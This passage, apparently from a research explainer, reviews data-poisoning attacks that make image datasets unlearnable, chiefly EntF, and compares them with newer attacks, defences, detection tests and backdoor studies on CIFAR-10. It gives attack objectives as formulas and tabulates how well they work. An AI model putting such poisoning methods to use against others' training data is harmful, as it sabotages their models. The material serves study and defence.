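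At 80% the extra harm disappears. Keeping the poisoned images gives a 0.33-point advantage, which is small enough to be chance, but the contrast with the other rows is probably real. The likely explanation is that poisoned images contain some correct information about their classes along with misleading features. A model with 40,000 clean images gains little from the correct information, so the misleading features make it worse overall, but with only 10,000 clean images it gains enough to roughly cancel the harm.

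Shortcut attacks lose much more of their effect when some of the training data is clean. Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tested seven of them against standard training on CIFAR-10, mostly with a poison budget of 25/255, and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy was between 8.2% and 21.8% when every image was poisoned, but rose to between 86.4% and 93.8% when 20% of the images were clean, close to the 94.1% reached on clean data. The clean images do not contain the shortcut, so a model has to learn the actual objects to classify them. Yu and Sakuma's own attack, designed for partly poisoned datasets, still left accuracy at 90.9% with 80% of the images poisoned at a budget of 8/255.

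EntF, by contrast, still lowered an adversarially trained victim's accuracy by 11.32 points when 20% of the data was clean, which is 85% of its full effect. But discarding the poisoned images would have reduced it by about the same amount, 11.65 points. With this much clean data, EntF remains effective because the victim has less good data to learn from, and the poisoned images do no measurable harm beyond that.

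Wen et al. partly relaxed the assumption that the poisoner holds the full clean dataset by computing the class centroids from only the images to be poisoned. This changed accuracy by at most 0.45 points, so computing the centroids does not require much data. But a poisoner with only a fifth of the dataset would also have to train the reference model on that fifth, which would probably make the model worse.

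The 83% figure applies when every image is poisoned. If the poisoned images were useless, a model trained only on them would guess at random and score 10%. It scores 71.57%, so it still learns a great deal from them. According to Wen et al., a model trained only on clean images does equally badly when 83% of them are missing, so 50,000 poisoned images are about as useful for training as 8,500 clean ones. This is consistent with the table, where discarding 80% of the data leaves 73.23% accuracy and each further cut lowers accuracy by more than the last.

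The equivalence sounds more dramatic than a loss of 13.31 points because CIFAR-10 contains more images than a classifier needs to do fairly well. Discarding 60% of them lowers accuracy by only 5.72 points. The practical value of a poisoned dataset depends on how many clean images the victim already has. Someone with no other images of these classes could train a usable but mediocre classifier. Someone with 10,000 clean images would gain almost nothing by adding 40,000 poisoned ones, and someone with 20,000 clean images would lose 3.32 points by adding 30,000 poisoned ones.

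## Which defences help, and what has later work found?

A victim who suspects EntF can combine adversarial training with defences that weaken shortcut poisons. These defences alter the training images enough to damage the added pattern. Wen et al. tested six of them on CIFAR-10, with the poison and adversarial training budgets both at 8/255.

| Added to adversarial training | Clean test accuracy |
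|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.57% |
| Random noise | 71.88% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 71.84% |
| JPEG compression | 70.40% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of the image) | 69.81% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 68.85% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 68.67% |

The largest gain was 0.31 points, and four of the six measures lowered accuracy. Greyscale conversion gave the lowest accuracy, although it works well against Huang and colleagues' noise. Wen et al. give no results for these combinations on clean data, so some of the decline may be the normal effect of discarding colour or covering part of a picture. The lack of a real gain is unsurprising, since EntF does not rely on a shortcut that such changes could disrupt.

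### Defences designed against EntF

Wen et al. also considered victims who know something about the attack but still have only poisoned images, so any model they train is affected by the poison. They argue that a victim with a clean, robust model for the same classes could use that model and ignore the poisoned data.

A victim who knows only that the poison entangles features can look for images from different classes whose features lie close together, and delete them. Wen et al. deleted various proportions of these images, and the best accuracy was 72.43%. The poisoner has altered every image, so the remaining ones are poisoned too, and each deletion makes the dataset smaller.

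A victim who knows the exact EntF-push formula can try to reverse it by moving each image's features back towards the centroid of its class. This raised accuracy to 75.32%, the best result among Wen et al.'s adaptive defences, but recovered only 28% of the 13.31 points lost. Accuracy was 72.97% in a variant where the victim also used the features of a clean model trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, as a guide. Wen et al. did not try this with larger pre-trained models, whose features might work better.

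Defenders can also use the same knowledge to modify adversarial training itself. Wen et al. changed the inner search to find the perturbation that moves the image's features farthest from their class centroid, instead of the one that most increases the classification loss. This version reached 72.99% accuracy on the poisoned data, 1.42 points above ordinary adversarial training. But it also did better on clean data, reaching 86.84%, a gain of 1.96 points. The poison therefore lowers its accuracy by 13.85 points, slightly more than it lowers the ordinary method's. Wen et al. suspect that the centroids are a poor guide early in training, when the model has learned little.

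Wen suggests that better defences might come from research on learning with wrong labels, the kind of poisoning that inspired EntF.

### Choosing the training budget freely

The defences so far keep the training budget at 8/255. A victim who only wants an accurate model could lower the budget or give up adversarial training. Plain EntF is vulnerable to this because its robust reference model leaves many non-robust features that standard training can use.

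Wen's hybrid attack tries to close this gap by computing each perturbation against several reference models at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta_{poi}\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{poi}} \big\|F^{ST}_{L-1}(x+\delta_{poi})-\mu^{ST}_y\big\|_2+\sum_i \lambda_i\big\|F^{AT_i}_{L-1}(x+\delta_{poi})-\mu^{AT_i}_y\big\|_2$$

Here $F^{ST}$ is a reference model from standard training, and each $F^{AT_i}$ is an adversarially trained one. Every model has its own class centroids $\mu_y$, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set how much each adversarially trained model counts. Wen et al. used two adversarially trained models, with training budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The perturbation has to move the image away from its class centroid in all three feature spaces.

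Wen et al. compared joint optimisation with a simpler method that computes one perturbation with a standard model and another with a robust model, then averages them. The average stays within the poison budget but reduces the victim's accuracy less. With a poison budget of 8/255, the victim's best accuracy was 82.30% after averaging and 76.55% after joint optimisation.

The next table shows what a victim can achieve at each training budget when the poison budget is 8/255.

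| Training budget | Clean data | AdvPoison | REM | AdvPoison with hybrid reference models | Hybrid EntF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.59% | 9.91% | 25.59% | 4.16% | 12.93% |
| 4/255 | 90.31% | 88.98% | 46.57% | 82.74% | 76.55% |
| 8/255 | 84.88% | 83.11% | 84.21% | 78.65% | 74.30% |
| 16/255 | 73.78% | 71.31% | 85.76% | 67.17% | 65.75% |
| Best of the four | 94.59% | 88.98% | 85.76% | 82.74% | 76.55% |

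Hybrid EntF lowers the best attainable accuracy by 18.04 points, compared with 5.61 for AdvPoison. When Wen et al. gave AdvPoison the same mix of reference models, the drop increased to 11.85 points. AdvPoison can therefore achieve about two thirds of the hybrid attack's effect without EntF's feature distances.

The victim's best result against hybrid EntF comes at a training budget of 4/255, which is below the poison budget, so the guarantee in Tao and colleagues' theorem does not apply. A victim who meets the theorem's condition reaches at most 74.30% accuracy. Covering standard training as well makes the attack weaker against adversarial training, since plain EntF reduces accuracy to 71.57% when the poison and training budgets are both 8/255.

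Wen et al. tested only four training budgets, and the victim's accuracy rose from 12.93% to 76.55% between the first two. A budget between those tested might give accuracy above 76.55%.

In the REM column, the victim unexpectedly does 12 points better with poisoned images than with clean ones at a training budget of 16/255. REM's loss-reducing noise may make the images easier to learn for a model that struggles with such a large training budget.

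To find the best budget, the victim needs some clean labelled images for testing, because accuracy on images held back from the poisoned dataset can be badly misleading. Zhu, Yu and Gao used standard training on five shortcut poisons and measured at least 99.98% accuracy on held-back poisoned images, but only 10.02% to 15.27% on clean ones.

### Newer attacks

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* marks EntF as robust in its table of methods for protecting images. It marks REM the same way, although REM fails when the two budgets are equal, so the mark is weak evidence of how robust EntF is.

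In 2026, Zhu, Miao and colleagues published the most detailed later test of EntF, along with their new attack, MI-UE ("mutual information unlearnable examples"). The poison budget was 8/255 and the victim trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training budget | Clean data | EntF | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45% | 91.96% | 9.95% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 81.38% | 17.39% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 77.95% | 31.79% |
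| 6/255 | 87.54% | 76.84% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 75.72% | 70.56% |

With equal budgets, EntF lowered the victim's accuracy by 9.38 points, less than the 13.31 that Wen and colleagues reported. None of the other eight older attacks in the comparison lowered it by more than 2.40 points. But a victim who can choose the training budget can avoid most of the damage by using standard training, which gave 91.96% accuracy on the EntF images, only 2.49 points below the result on clean data. Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested plain EntF, not the hybrid version that Wen and colleagues designed to prevent this.

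MI-UE did more damage than EntF at every training budget, and it works in nearly the opposite way. It alternates between training a reference model on the poisoned images and adjusting the perturbations to make image features more alike within each class and less alike between classes. When Wen et al. moved images towards their own class centroids, using a fixed reference model trained on clean data, the victim's accuracy went up. But MI-UE's reference model learns from the poisoned images as they change, so the perturbations can strengthen patterns that clean images lack.

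This result weakens the case that a poison must entangle features to work when the budgets are equal. The evidence is inconclusive because classes that are well separated in MI-UE's reference model could still overlap in the features of an adversarially trained victim. It is also unclear how well MI-UE would work against a larger training budget. The victim's accuracy rose by 25 points between 6/255 and 8/255, the largest budget in the comparison, and might keep rising beyond that.

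A November 2025 attack is closer in spirit to EntF. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to increase the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_c\, p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

$p(y=c\mid x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $c$. If cats and dogs are equally common at a given $x$, even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time there, as in the earlier invented example where each dog ended up at the same point as a cat.

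Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs. Zhang and colleagues estimate them for each image from the labels of the other images, giving more weight to images with similar features. They then use projected gradient steps to change the pixels, by at most 8/255, to increase the estimated Bayes error. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and their plots show features of different classes overlapping.

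The theorem is weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. It guarantees only that the estimated Bayes error will not fall if the steps are small enough. For photographs, that estimate depends on the features of one particular network. People can still recognise the altered pictures, so a classifier that uses other features might also label them correctly.

After standard training on the altered images, accuracy was 28.12%. Unlike most shortcut poisons, the attack still works when the altered images are mixed with clean data. A model trained on half of the original CIFAR-10 images reached 91.16%, but adding altered versions of the other half lowered its accuracy to 69.68%.

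Adversarial training raised accuracy on the fully altered dataset to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues call this 21.5% lower than training on the original images, but they are comparing it with standard training, which gives about 95%. They report no result for adversarial training on clean data. Other groups get about 85% that way with a training budget of 8/255, so if Zhang and colleagues used that budget, the poison accounts for only about half of the gap. EntF causes a similar loss of roughly 10 points. Zhang and colleagues did compare the two attacks under standard training, where theirs reduced accuracy by 9% more on average, but plain EntF is weakest in that setting.

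### Newer defences

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* lists eleven methods for making poisoned images useful again. It calls them "attacks" because it is written from the point of view of people who poison their own data to protect it. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested several such defences on EntF and seven other CIFAR-10 poisons.

| Defence | Accuracy on EntF | Lowest accuracy on the other seven poisons |
|---|---|---|
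| None (standard training) | 83.10% | 7.19% |
| Adversarial training | 73.61% | 81.06% |
| ISS | 77.02% | 67.11% |
| UEraser | 87.40% | 47.46% |
| Strong augmentation | 90.84% | 56.96% |
| Fixed adversarial noise | 48.15% | 10.72% |
| Strong augmentation with fixed noise | 88.17% | 61.19% |

ISS (Image Shortcut Squeezing) compresses the images, while UEraser uses data augmentation. The "strong augmentation" in the table randomly crops and resizes images, flips them, changes their colours and sometimes removes colour. To make the fixed noise, Zhu, Yu and Gao adversarially trained a small two-layer network and used it to perturb each image once, before the main training. Using this noise with strong augmentation took about 80 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 270 for adversarial training.

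Zhu, Yu and Gao found that strong augmentation worked best against EntF, although Wen et al.'s augmentations had failed. The training method probably explains the difference. Wen et al. combined augmentation with adversarial training, which makes the model rely on the robust features that EntF has altered, while Zhu, Yu and Gao used standard training, which lets the model use other features. Compression removes fine detail that a model could have used under standard training, which is probably why it reduced accuracy on EntF images from 83.10% to 77.02%.

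A victim who does not know which poison to expect might still prefer adversarial training. Its worst result across the eight poisons was 73.61%, compared with 67.11% for ISS and 61.19% for strong augmentation with fixed noise.

Other recent defences try to purify the images with generative models, which reconstruct each picture and ideally leave out the perturbation. Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested three of them (AVATAR, D-VAE and LE) on MI-UE and seven older poisons. Accuracy was always between 84.30% and 91.49%, so MI-UE is much more effective against adversarial training than against purification. The test did not include EntF, which might be harder to remove than most poisons because its perturbations follow the content of the picture and look less like noise.

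The evidence on detection also comes from poisons other than Wen et al.'s. Zhu, Yu and Gao train a very simple network on a suspect dataset and flag the dataset if the network fits more than 70% of it. A two-layer network fits only 57.33% of clean CIFAR-10 but more than 96% of most of the poisoned versions they tried, because the poison gives it a shortcut to learn. In another test, they subtract half of the full brightness range from every pixel value, which destroys most of the picture but leaves many shortcuts readable. In their experiments, this test flagged datasets in which at least 60% of the images were poisoned.

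They did not run either test on EntF. Both tests flag data that is unusually easy to learn, but EntF makes data harder to learn, so it would probably go undetected.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

None of these results show whether adversarial training stops targeted poisoning or backdoor attacks. Those attacks usually leave overall accuracy intact, so the theorem about clean error does not cover the harm they do. A visible trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, can also change pixel values by far more than 8/255.

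Separate studies have tested adversarial training against targeted and backdoor attacks. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) adapted adversarial training by creating poisons during training and inserting them into the batches of images. They report that this protected models against both kinds of attack, including attacks designed with the defence in mind. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that success depends on which perturbations the training uses. Spatial perturbations, which move or distort parts of the image, gave good protection against small patches used as triggers.

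Wen et al. did not test language models. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* lists a few methods for poisoning text but does not assess their robustness.
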